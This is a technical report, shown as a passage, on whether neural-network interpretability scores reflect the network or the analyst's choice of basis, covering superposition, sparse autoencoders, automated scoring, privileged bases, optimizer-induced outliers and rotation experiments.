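# Whether interpretability belongs to a neural network or to the decomposition an analyst chooses

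## What an interpretability score is computed on

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Researchers pick out parts of a network, describe in words what makes each part respond, and give each description an interpretability score that measures how good it is. They report scores for single parts and average them over thousands of parts to compare methods or whole networks.

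An interpretability score is computed on parts of a network that an analyst has chosen. Neurons look like natural parts, but researchers also score rotated axes and the entries of learned dictionaries, and the scores differ. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, points out that anyone who receives a trained network gets its weights and can record its activity on any input, but isn't told which directions carry meaning. So when an analyst reports that most of a layer is interpretable, it is unclear how much of that result describes the layer and how much describes the analyst's choice of parts.

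### Points, axes and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model produces an activation vector, which is a list with one number per neuron. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, but suppose a layer has only three and produces (3, 0, 4) on text about cats and (4, 0, −3) on text about cars.

Each list is a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. A set of axes is called a basis, and an analyst can choose a different one. In this example, the first new axis runs along (0.6, 0, 0.8), the second along (0.8, 0, −0.6), and the third along the second neuron's original axis. We find a point's coordinate on an axis by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The cat text's coordinate is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 on the first new axis and 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0 on the second.

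| Text | Read on the neurons | Read on the rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| About cats | (3, 0, 4) | (5, 0, 0) |
| About cars | (4, 0, −3) | (0, 5, 0) |

The points have not moved. On the neurons, though, the first number is large for cats and for cars, and on the rotated axes each topic has a number to itself. A direction is any arrow of this kind from the origin, whether or not it lies along a neuron. (Some layers do give their neuron axes a special role, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately.)

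### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, like the first neuron above. Such neurons are common. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that in large language models it seems rare for a neuron to match one clean property of the input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review by Bereska and Gavves (2024), lists three explanations for polysemantic neurons. The meaningful directions may be perpendicular to one another but not aligned with individual neurons, as in the table. Noise during training, such as randomly switching off neurons, may push a network to spread one property over several neurons. Or the layer may store more properties than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

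Extending the example shows how superposition works. Three dimensions have room for only three mutually perpendicular directions. Suppose the third rotated axis already carries its own topic, and the network also has to store boats. The boat direction must then overlap with at least one axis. If it runs along the diagonal, equally close to all three axes, a boat text of strength 5 gives a reading of about 2.9 on the cat axis even if the text doesn't mention cats. This interference falls in a space with many dimensions, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, and it falls further if the properties rarely occur together.

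Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks that had to compress five properties into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the properties were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. How much such a layer holds also depends on the decoder used to read it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with two rare properties stored in a single dimension. A decoder that can set negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly as they get rarer, but the best purely linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

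Whether large language models use superposition is less settled than the term's popularity suggests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes it as a hypothesis, and cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. If neurons are polysemantic only because the features are tilted relative to the neuron axes, an analyst can separate the features by rotating the axes. Under superposition, no set of axes with one per dimension can separate them all, so the analyst has to look for more features than there are dimensions, without knowing how many.

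All of this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that meaningful properties correspond to directions. Under this hypothesis, when a property is present, the network adds a vector in that property's fixed direction, longer if the property is stronger, and the activation vector is the sum of these vectors. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every concept works this way, from a weak version, in which some do. They find good support for the weak version and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one.

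The usual word for such a property is "feature", which has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The first, "any function of the input", is too loose because it covers cat-plus-car and cat-minus-car, which look like mixtures of features, as well as cat and car, which look like features themselves. The second, "anything a human can understand", is too narrow because a protein-folding model might find a chemical structure that no chemist has a word for. They tentatively settle on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admit that it is slightly circular. Bereska and Gavves instead define features as units that cannot be split into simpler independent factors.

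Rotating the example's two clean axes, cat and car, by 45 degrees turns them into the mixtures cat-plus-car and cat-minus-car, which reconstruct every activation vector equally well. If these are the wrong axes, something other than the geometry must make them wrong: how rarely each one is active, what later layers do with them, or which concepts people have words for.

### How to score one unit

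In this report, a unit is any part that an analyst scores. It may be a neuron, a rotated axis, or a latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, and each latent is one entry in that dictionary. The scoring procedure is much the same for all three.

Automated interpretability scoring goes back to OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activity token by token, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. A little over 1,000 neurons reached 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

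Predicting a unit's activation on every token takes a lot of compute. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, therefore introduced a less compute-intensive test called detection, the running example from here on. They ran a model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each unit was active. A language model, the explainer, then received 40 short passages that activate the unit, with the active tokens highlighted, and described what the passages had in common. Another language model, the scorer, received that description and new, unmarked passages, and had to pick out the ones that activate the unit. In their comparisons, the test set held 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the unit's activation range, and 100 on which the unit was inactive.

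A natural way to turn the answers into a score is balanced accuracy, the average of two success rates:

score = ½ × (share of active passages marked "yes" + share of silent passages marked "no")

A scorer that classifies 80 of the 100 active passages and 64 of the 100 silent ones correctly scores 0.72, while random guessing averages 0.5. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also found an average detection score of 0.72 for the latents of SAEs with about 32,000 entries. A latent with the description "percent symbols marking numerical values" scored 0.95. Another, which the explainer could only describe as "punctuation marks", scored 0.49.

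A high score means that the description predicts when the unit is active. As Shi and colleagues stress, it does not show whether the network uses the unit for anything. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested OpenAI's explanations more strictly and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and were of little use for predicting what a neuron causes.

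### A network, a decomposition and a judge

Every score of this kind takes three inputs: the network N, the decomposition D and the judge J. The decomposition is the rule that splits an activation vector into units. The judge is the whole testing apparatus, which consists of the explainer, the scorer, the texts and the formula. The average score over all units is s(N, D, J).

The three-neuron layer shows how D affects the score. Suppose the layer outputs zeros on every other topic, and a unit counts as active when its value is above zero. The first neuron is active on cats and cars equally often, so the description "text about cats" catches half of its active passages and scores 0.75. The third neuron is active only for cats and scores 1.0. The second is never active, so it has no score. The two scored neurons average 0.875, while the two rotated axes that are ever active average 1.0 with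 the same network and the same judge. J also affects the score. If the explainer may write "cats or cars", the first neuron scores 1.0 and the gap disappears, though listing topics this way would hardly work for a neuron active on twenty of them.

The same thing happens in real models. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE latents score well above the neurons of the same networks, even after they made the neurons sparse by keeping only the most active ones. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), latents from transcoders, which are trained to imitate a layer's computation rather than reconstruct its activations, scored higher still.

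Scores vary with the judge more than one might hope. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard test suite for SAEs, uses a form of detection with only 14 passages per latent, ten of them drawn at random. Since a random passage will seldom activate a sparse latent, a scorer that always answered "no" would be about 71% accurate. This figure is close to the 0.72 above, but the two are not comparable.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far such choices move the result. They varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation, and compared the effect with that of swapping one SAE design for another. On the larger of their two models, SAE design accounted for 11% of the variance in detection scores and the corpus for 50%. Detection was still the most stable of their four scores. Some of the corpus effect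 is legitimate, because a latent for program code should behave differently on Wikipedia. They also compared only SAEs with SAEs, so the small share for design does not show that the decomposition matters little in general.

A judge's score can depend on something other than the explanation. In fuzzing, a close relative of detection, the judge sees a passage with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that on one public collection a rule that checks only whether the middle token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, but a rule that only counts them does nearly as well. Detection has no marks, so it avoids this flaw. Across 81 explanations, Paulo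 and colleagues measured a moderate rank correlation of 0.59 between detection scores and human ratings.

### What it could mean for a score to belong to the network

Hold the judge fixed. There are then at least three things someone might mean by calling s(N, D, J) a fact about the network.

They might mean that **some property of the network N determines the right decomposition D**, regardless of how anyone describes N, and that the network's score is the score of that D. If so, people who search for the decomposition separately should find the same one. The score could still be low, because the network's own units might be ones that nobody has words for.

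They might mean that the score is the same under all reasonable decompositions, so nobody needs to choose one. This is false for the toy layer, which scores 0.875 under one decomposition and 1.0 under another. A weaker claim could still be true. If one network outscores another under every reasonable decomposition, the ranking is a property of the networks, even though the scores depend on the decomposition. Both claims depend heavily on which decompositions count as reasonable.

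Or they might mean that **the score is the best that any decomposition in a stated class achieves**. Among rotations, the toy layer's best score is 1.0. The best score is a well-defined property of the network even when many decompositions achieve it, although in practice a search only gives a lower bound. The class has to be stated because if it is wide enough, every network scores perfectly, including an untrained one. For example, if units can be any function of the input, an analyst can define a unit that is active exactly when the text mentions cats.

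People care which of these holds because Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2022 to be able to "identify and enumerate over all features" of a model. With a complete list, one could check that no combination of features implements deliberate deception, and stop worrying about dangers that nobody had thought to test for. In a network without superposition whose features line up with its neurons, the list of features is the list of neurons. In other networks, someone has to find the feature directions afterwards, and Elhage and colleagues concede that it is then hard to know how many there are.

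Paulo and Belrose observe that this hope seems to presuppose a unique, objective decomposition. After training SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights and getting different latents, they concluded that a dictionary is better seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, takes a similar view and adds a reason: if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only rebuilds activations can separate them without further assumptions. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a mathematical study of what such methods converge to, some patterns researchers find in dictionaries come from the tool rather than the network.

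On this rival view, a latent for percent signs is still useful for finding percent signs, whatever other dictionaries contain. But if a dictionary has no latent for deception, we can't infer that the network doesn't represent deception, because the dictionary may just have divided the space another way.

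## When the axes of a layer are special

Switching from neurons to rotated axes in the toy layer changed the analyst's description but left the network unchanged. One can also rotate the network itself, by changing its weights, and check whether its outputs change. If no rotation changes them, nothing the network computes favours the neuron axes over the rotated ones; otherwise, the neuron axes have a role that other directions lack.

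### Rotating a linear layer

Take a piece of a network with two weight matrices and nothing between them. The first matrix turns the input x into the activation vector h = W₁x, and the second turns h into the output W₂h. Let O be a rotation and O⁻¹ the rotation that undoes it. Now replace W₁ by OW₁ and W₂ by W₂O⁻¹. The activation vector becomes Oh, and the output is

W₂O⁻¹ × OW₁x = W₂W₁x

which is the old output, whatever the input.

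Suppose a neuron in the layer after the toy layer applies weights (0.6, 0, 0.8) to the cat vector (3, 0, 4) and gets 5. After the rotation, cat text produces (5, 0, 0) and the weights become (1, 0, 0), so the neuron still gets 5. The two networks behave identically on every text, but their neurons average 0.875 before the rotation and 1.0 after it.

Any invertible matrix would work in place of O. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) gives the example of word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a model's input. Multiplying them all by a random invertible matrix, and the next weights by its inverse, gives the same model with completely different coordinates. So researchers find a gender direction by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman", rather than by searching the coordinates for one.

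### Why ReLU breaks the symmetry

Most networks apply, between the two matrices, an elementwise nonlinear function, which acts on each number separately. The simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

ReLU turns the vector h = (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate h by 45 degrees counterclockwise, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1). If we rotate h by 45 degrees clockwise instead, we get (0, −√2), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and rotating back still gives (0, 0). So the output for the same vector depends on the axes along which ReLU acts.

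Changing the later weights generally can't undo the effect of rotating a ReLU layer. Each ReLU neuron puts a bend in the network's function where its input crosses zero, and rotating the layer moves these bends. A later matrix can scale a bend or cancel it against another, but it can't move it.

Two kinds of change to a ReLU layer preserve the network's output. An analyst can reorder the neurons, as long as their outgoing weights move with them. An analyst can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, because ReLU(2a) = 2 × ReLU(a). (A negative number doesn't work, since ReLU(−a) is not −ReLU(a).) Both changes leave every neuron active on the same texts as before. Smoother functions such as GELU, which GPT-2 uses, allow only the reordering.

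### Privileged does not mean interpretable

Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when part of the architecture, such as an elementwise function, makes its directions special and so may encourage features to align with them. They usually reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of such a basis. They think it makes sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable only if the basis is privileged, because otherwise there is no reason to expect an axis to be more interpretable than a random direction.

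A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons, but they may not, and under superposition some cannot. Elhage and colleagues distinguish the case where every feature has its own neuron from the case where every feature uses only a few neurons. A privileged basis is necessary for either arrangement but not sufficient. So showing that a layer's axes are special does not show that anyone could describe what they respond to.

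### Special coordinates where there should be none

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has both kinds of layer. For each token it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each block multiplies this vector by one matrix, computes something from the result, multiplies the output by another matrix, and adds it back to the stream. Blocks called MLPs apply an elementwise function between the two matrices, so MLP neurons have a privileged basis.

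Nothing like this acts on the residual stream. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) shows that if you rotate the input embeddings and everything the blocks write to the stream, then undo the rotation wherever a block or the output layer reads from it, you get a different network with the same outputs. Even a strong feature should therefore be spread thinly over the coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 dimensions, a randomly oriented feature has a component of about 1/√1280, or 3%, of its length along a typical coordinate.

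Trained transformers don't look like this. Tim Dettmers found that some coordinates of large models take values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, asked why these outliers should fall on individual coordinates. They looked for outliers in a 200-million-parameter model, using Dettmers's cutoff of 6 in absolute value. Over a batch of 131,072 tokens, a typical layer had outliers on 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates.

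Since a cutoff of 6 is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, a standard measure of how far a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme ones:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ ÷ [average of (x − mean)²]²

Here x runs over the coordinates of one activation vector, and the result is averaged over many tokens. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space roughly follow a normal distribution, and so do those of a sum of such directions. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, so the stream should score about 3 if features point in random directions. A vector with a single nonzero entry among 1,280 scores about 1,278.

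The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3. When Elhage, Lasenby and Olah applied a random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values are tied to the model's original axes. A kurtosis well above 3 means that the axes are special, but they could also be special when the kurtosis is 3, because features whose strengths follow a bell curve would produce that value.

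### Two suspects cleared

One possible cause was LayerNorm, which rescales the stream before each block uses it. Standard LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates and then gives each coordinate its own learned scale, so it treats the axes slightly differently from other directions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained a model with a version that skips the subtraction and uses a single scale for all coordinates. The model performed as well as the original, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

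Another possible explanation was rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and lose some of it when they add large numbers to small ones, so a network might do better by keeping large features on their own coordinates. If so, rotating a trained model should increase its loss. They multiplied every matrix that touches the stream by a random rotation or its inverse, and the loss changed by far less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

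Rounding could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. The first model used the same rotation everywhere, so all blocks computed in one basis and the stream used another. The second used a different rotation for every read and every write. Both learned about as well as the ordinary model, and in both the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

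With the common rotation, the outliers reappeared at nearly full strength when the activations were rotated into the basis where the blocks compute. With separate rotations, only small traces remained, in early layers. The outliers seem to build up only when many layers share the same axes. Since the models did no worse without them, the special coordinates look like a side effect of training rather than something transformers need.

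### The optimizer

That left Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simpler alternative, subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights. The gradient is the list of numbers that gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. Adam keeps a running record of each weight's gradient and divides that weight's step by the gradient's typical size.

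Adam's path depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. Suppose the gradient for two weights stays at (3, 4) for many steps. SGD moves in proportion to (3, 4), while Adam divides each entry by its own size and so moves in proportion to (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), SGD takes the same step as before, but Adam moves in proportion to (1, 0), which is along the gradient and a different direction from its previous step.

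*An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* concludes that if two transformers differ only by a rotation of the residual stream and train with SGD on the same data in the same order, they give the same outputs at every step. If they train with Adam instead, their outputs diverge. On these grounds, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah attributed the stream's special axes to Adam, but only provisionally, because they had reached that explanation by elimination and some unidentified mechanism could still be at work.

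The direct test is to change only the optimizer. A later replication did this with a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 under Adam but stayed near zero under SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients. However, SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran a wider comparison on GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. They also built OrthoAdam, a variant of Adam that rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's update in the rotated coordinates, and rotates that update back. In the table, lower perplexity means better prediction of text.

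| Optimizer | Scales in the normalization step | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One for all coordinates | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam without the averaged gradient) | One for all coordinates | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | One for all coordinates | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | One for all coordinates | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One for all coordinates | 3.0 | 26.8 |
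| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | Standard LayerNorm | 188.4 | 26.6 |

SGD can avoid outliers without training a worse model. With momentum, it ended with better perplexity than Adam, though after eight times as much training. OrthoAdam is a more informative comparison because it keeps Adam's separate step sizes and changes only the axes along which Adam computes them. It uses a different random matrix for each set of weights, so the layers no longer share a preferred basis, much as in the model with separate rotations. The result held at 1.4 billion parameters, where kurtosis (excluding the first token of each text) fell from 352 to 3.0 with no loss in perplexity.

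The last two rows show that restoring the per-coordinate scales brings the outliers back, even without ordinary Adam. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah had shown that removing LayerNorm's preference for the axes doesn't eliminate the outliers while Adam is running. That left open whether LayerNorm can produce them by itself, and these rows suggest that it can. Kaul and colleagues also had to modify the attention mechanism, because large outliers persisted at the first token with its usual form. So Adam is a cause, probably the main one in ordinary training, but not the only one.

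Other evidence supports this. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that outliers shrink when Adam is set to vary its step sizes less between parameters, and also when the learning rate, which scales every step, is smaller. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) finds that higher learning rates produce larger outliers under every optimizer it compares. The smallest outliers appear under Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe Muon as "eliminating privileged bases", though they combine it with a single-scale normalization step and an extra learned matrix after the embeddings.

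Most of these researchers care about outliers because outliers make it hard to store a model's numbers in fewer bits. For interpretability, the question is whether an outlier coordinate means anything. Kaul and colleagues suspect that it doesn't, since the same coordinates are extreme whatever the text. If they are right, the outlier coordinates are privileged axes that carry no meaning to interpret. *S2D* (2026), another paper on compression, argues that the strongest directions in the weights do carry meaning, but that their extreme size is mostly an artifact of the optimizer.

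### Moving the special axes on purpose

The argument about ReLU predicts that an elementwise function makes the neuron axes special only because it happens to act along them. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, a single-author workshop paper, tested this by making an activation function act along other axes. The usual elementwise tanh squashes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. Bird's version takes a rotated set of perpendicular axes b₁, b₂, … and squashes the reading on each of those:

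σ(x) = tanh(x · b₁) b₁ + tanh(x · b₂) b₂ + …

The networks were small autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and then rebuild the image from it. Bird removed other likely sources of special axes by training with momentum gradient descent and no normalization. In the main tests, no activation function came before the measured layer, so any alignment had to come from the learned weights rather than from a function directly changing the activations.

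To detect alignment, Bird rotates a cone through the plane spanned by two of the axes and measures the share of activation vectors inside it at each angle. The cone typically includes vectors with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to its centre line (within about 26 degrees). If activations cluster around the axes, the share rises each time the cone passes one and falls in between. If they are spread evenly, the share stays flat.

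The share showed no such pattern before training, but afterward it rose and fell in step with the rotated axes, showing that the activations had aligned with the activation function's new axes. In a network with ten neurons, Bird ran the same sweep on the ordinary neuron axes and on random ones, and neither gave a comparable signal.

Special directions can repel activations as well as attract them. Bird also tried activation functions built on one more direction than the layer has dimensions, spread evenly through the space. The activations gathered between these directions in the small networks and on them in the larger ones. Bird also found a few hand-picked axes that seemed to respond to things like sky and water, but other axes in the same network showed no such preference. These are tiny networks trained on images of digits and everyday objects, so the experiment is good evidence about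 what activation functions can do, but weaker evidence about how neatly a language model's neurons line up with anything.

### Do independently trained transformers share axes?

McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that two separately trained transformers differ by something much closer to a random rotation than to a reordering of coordinates. If a few coordinates of the residual stream are special, one might instead expect the two models to resemble each other once their coordinates are matched. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its claims need more checking than the rest of the evidence here.

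McCann compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model with a 512-dimensional stream, each with a different random seed. For each pair tested, he ran the same text through both models and computed the rotation R that best aligned one set of activations with the other. An SAE trained on one model's stream reconstructed another model's activations poorly, and from the third layer's output onward it did worse than guessing the average activation. After the rotation, the same SAE recovered 85% to 99% of the variance.

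To show that R is random, McCann measures its distance from the identity matrix. A random rotation in 512 dimensions should be about √(2 × 512) = 32.00 away, and the fitted ones averaged 31.99. This match doesn't rule out a reordering of the coordinates, because a matrix that only reorders them, leaving none in place, is also exactly 32.00 away. The distance from R to the nearest reordering is better evidence. It is 29.6, and it would be zero if the models differed only in the order of their coordinates. The angles through which R turns the space also match those of random rotations.

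A random rotation between the two models would be unsurprising under SGD, which favours no orientation of the stream, but EleutherAI trained the Pythia models with Adam, which favours the coordinates. The rotation is still compatible with special coordinates if Adam's preference affects only a handful of them. If five outlier coordinates in one model corresponded perfectly to five in the other, and everything else were randomly rotated, the distance to the nearest reordering would drop only from 29.6 to about 29.5. McCann's tests average over the whole space, so this match would hardly affect their results. He also subtracts the average activation before fitting, which removes any outlier that stays constant from token to token.

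R can also look random simply because the data do little to determine it in directions where the activations barely vary. Another result in the paper seems inconsistent with its main claim. McCann trained separate SAEs on the different models and found, without any rotation, that latents had counterparts with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. If the streams differed by a random rotation, the best match for a latent among some 4,000 candidates should have a similarity below 0.2. McCann takes the high figure to mean that the SAEs' output directions agree while their input directions don't, but a rotation of the stream should rotate both. The SAEs may have started from the same random directions and moved little from them during training.

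If the rotation result holds up, it limits how much the outliers matter to an analyst. Most of the information in a transformer's residual stream would lie along directions unrelated to the coordinate axes, and coordinate 17 in one model would have no particular counterpart in another.

Whether a layer's axes are special depends on its architecture and training, not on who examines the network. An MLP layer has special axes because of its activation function, and a residual stream has them if its optimizer or normalization step created them. An analyst can test for special axes by rotating the weights or computing the kurtosis of the activations, without writing descriptions or asking a judge to score them.

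## What rotating a layer does to its interpretability score

The outlier coordinates of the residual stream show that an axis can be special without being meaningful. A researcher can test whether a layer's original axes are more meaningful than others by rotating them and scoring the new axes with the same judge. This changes only the decomposition D in s(N, D, J) and keeps the network N and the judge J fixed. A rotation preserves the distances between activation vectors, so the layer still holds the same information.

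### Random directions that looked meaningful

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made an early, informal version of this comparison in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Researchers at the time interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what those images had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did this for single units and then for random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all the units in a layer.

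Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random directions. They used a small network that reads handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying photographs. In the digit network, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs for random directions also seemed to belong together. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in "the space, rather than the individual units". If they were right, every basis would score about the same and nobody would need to choose one. But they judged this by eye from a few rows of pictures and gave no count or score.

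### Counting concepts instead of looking at pictures

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured interpretability with a count rather than by visual impression. They assembled a set of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

They scored the 256 units of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. A convolutional unit gives a map of activations for each image, with one number per position. For each unit, Bau and colleagues chose a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset. They then enlarged the map to the size of the image, kept the region above the threshold, and compared it with the pixels labelled "lamp", for example:

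IoU = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in either region

IoU (intersection over union) is calculated from pixel counts summed over the whole dataset. A unit counts as a detector if its best-matching concept has an IoU above 0.04. The layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect, so ten lamp detectors add only one to the score.

The cutoff is lenient. If a unit's region and the lamp labels each cover 1,000 pixels, they need to share only 77. Still, a region placed at random would usually score below 0.01. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not how networks rank. They also found that people accepted 71% of the method's labels for conv5 units that human raters had judged interpretable, compared with 91% of the descriptions written by other people.

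Bau and colleagues then drew a random rotation Q of the 256-dimensional space and replaced each activation vector f(x) with Qf(x). Each new unit was a random mixture of all 256 old ones. They also rotated the layer part of the way, using Qᵅ with α between 0 (no rotation) and 1 (the full rotation). In two dimensions, if Q turns the plane by 60 degrees, Qᵅ with α = 0.5 turns it by 30. In 256 dimensions, Q turns 128 separate planes, each by its own angle, and Qᵅ turns each plane by α times its angle.

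The number of concepts fell as α grew, and at the full rotation it was 80% lower. If most directions were as meaningful as the neurons, rotation would have changed which concepts the units detect but not how many. In a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on a larger set of places and one on the object photographs of ImageNet. The count fell in both, and it fell further in the places network, which had more detectors to begin with.

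The score counts distinct concepts, and several rotated units may have matched the same one, so an 80% drop doesn't mean that 80% of the units stopped detecting concepts. The rotated layer still detected about a fifth as many concepts as the original, so some random directions pass the test.

### Why the two results differ

An analyst who reads only the texts that activate a neuron most strongly can misjudge what it responds to. The toy layer's first neuron is active on cats as often as on cars, but its values are higher on cars, so an analyst who reads only its top texts would conclude that it detects only cars. A random direction can also appear to detect one thing, because the inputs furthest along it often come from a single group.

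IoU is a stricter test than inspecting top images because it covers every region the unit highlights in the dataset. It falls when the unit highlights something else and when the unit misses labelled examples. Zhou and colleagues found a random direction whose top images looked like a consistent set of heads, but whose IoU for heads was lower than that of the best single unit. So Szegedy and colleagues were probably right that random directions produce coherent rows of pictures, but this doesn't show that these directions match concepts as well as neurons do. They acknowledged that top images don't explain how a network behaves on other inputs.

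The choice of network is a less likely explanation, since Zhou and colleagues also found the drop in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Szegedy and colleagues had used the same kind of network, though possibly at a different layer. The labelled count also has a limitation, because it excludes any unit that responds to something outside the 1,197 concepts, however consistently it responds.

### Accuracy survives the rotation

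As with the linear layer earlier, an analyst can rotate conv5 and undo the rotation before the next step, which leaves the network's output unchanged for every image. But the rotated layer has 80% fewer detected concepts. Bau and colleagues concluded that interpretability is separate from discriminative power, the ability to tell classes apart, and that researchers have to measure the two separately.

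Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network can learn to use a rotated layer. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the upper layers from scratch, with and without a random rotation between the two. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) ran what looks like the same test and got the opposite result. They randomly rotated one layer of an image classifier with 92% accuracy, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. Accuracy fell sharply, and retraining didn't restore it. When they rotated and froze one layer after another, the error rose about as much as if they had never trained those layers.

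The results are compatible because the two teams applied their rotations at different points. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's output after the nonlinear function, so the next weight matrix could learn to undo the rotation. Brown and colleagues rotated the values before the nonlinear function, so the function acted along different axes. Later weights generally can't reverse that, as with ReLU earlier. Brown and colleagues' test shows that the network's computation depends on its neuron axes.

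### Do separately trained networks end up with the same axes?

If the task and the data determine the axes, two networks that start from different random weights should end up with matching neurons, apart from their order. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, tested this without concept labels. They ran the same images through both networks and computed the correlation rᵢⱼ between the responses of neuron i in one network and neuron j in the other. The similarity of the two networks is then

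s = the largest possible value of Σ Pᵢⱼrᵢⱼ

where Pᵢⱼ is the weight given to pairing i with j. The weights add up to 1, and each network's neurons share them equally. If both networks have the same number of neurons, s is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

Soft matching is more complicated than matching every neuron with its most similar partner, but the simpler rule would make a wide network resemble almost anything. Suppose networks X and Y have three neurons each, with no correlation between the two networks, and network Z has copies of all six. Under the simpler rule, X and Y both match Z perfectly. Soft matching gives each of them a similarity of 0.5 with Z, because each has counterparts for only half of Z's neurons.

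Khosla and Williams then gradually rotated one network of each pair, again using Qᵅ. They compared two copies of ResNet20, an image classifier, trained with different random seeds. They also compared ResNet20 with VGG16, which has a different architecture, and compared networks trained on different image collections with each other. In each comparison, similarity was highest on the native axes and fell as the rotation grew. They concluded that the networks converge on similar but not identical axes.

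Brown and colleagues drew a more sceptical conclusion from a similar measurement. They paired the neurons of two ResNet20s one to one and made the networks up to 32 times wider. The match stayed nearly constant and far below 1, the value it should have approached if wide networks shared a basis. Two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones at all but the narrowest widths.

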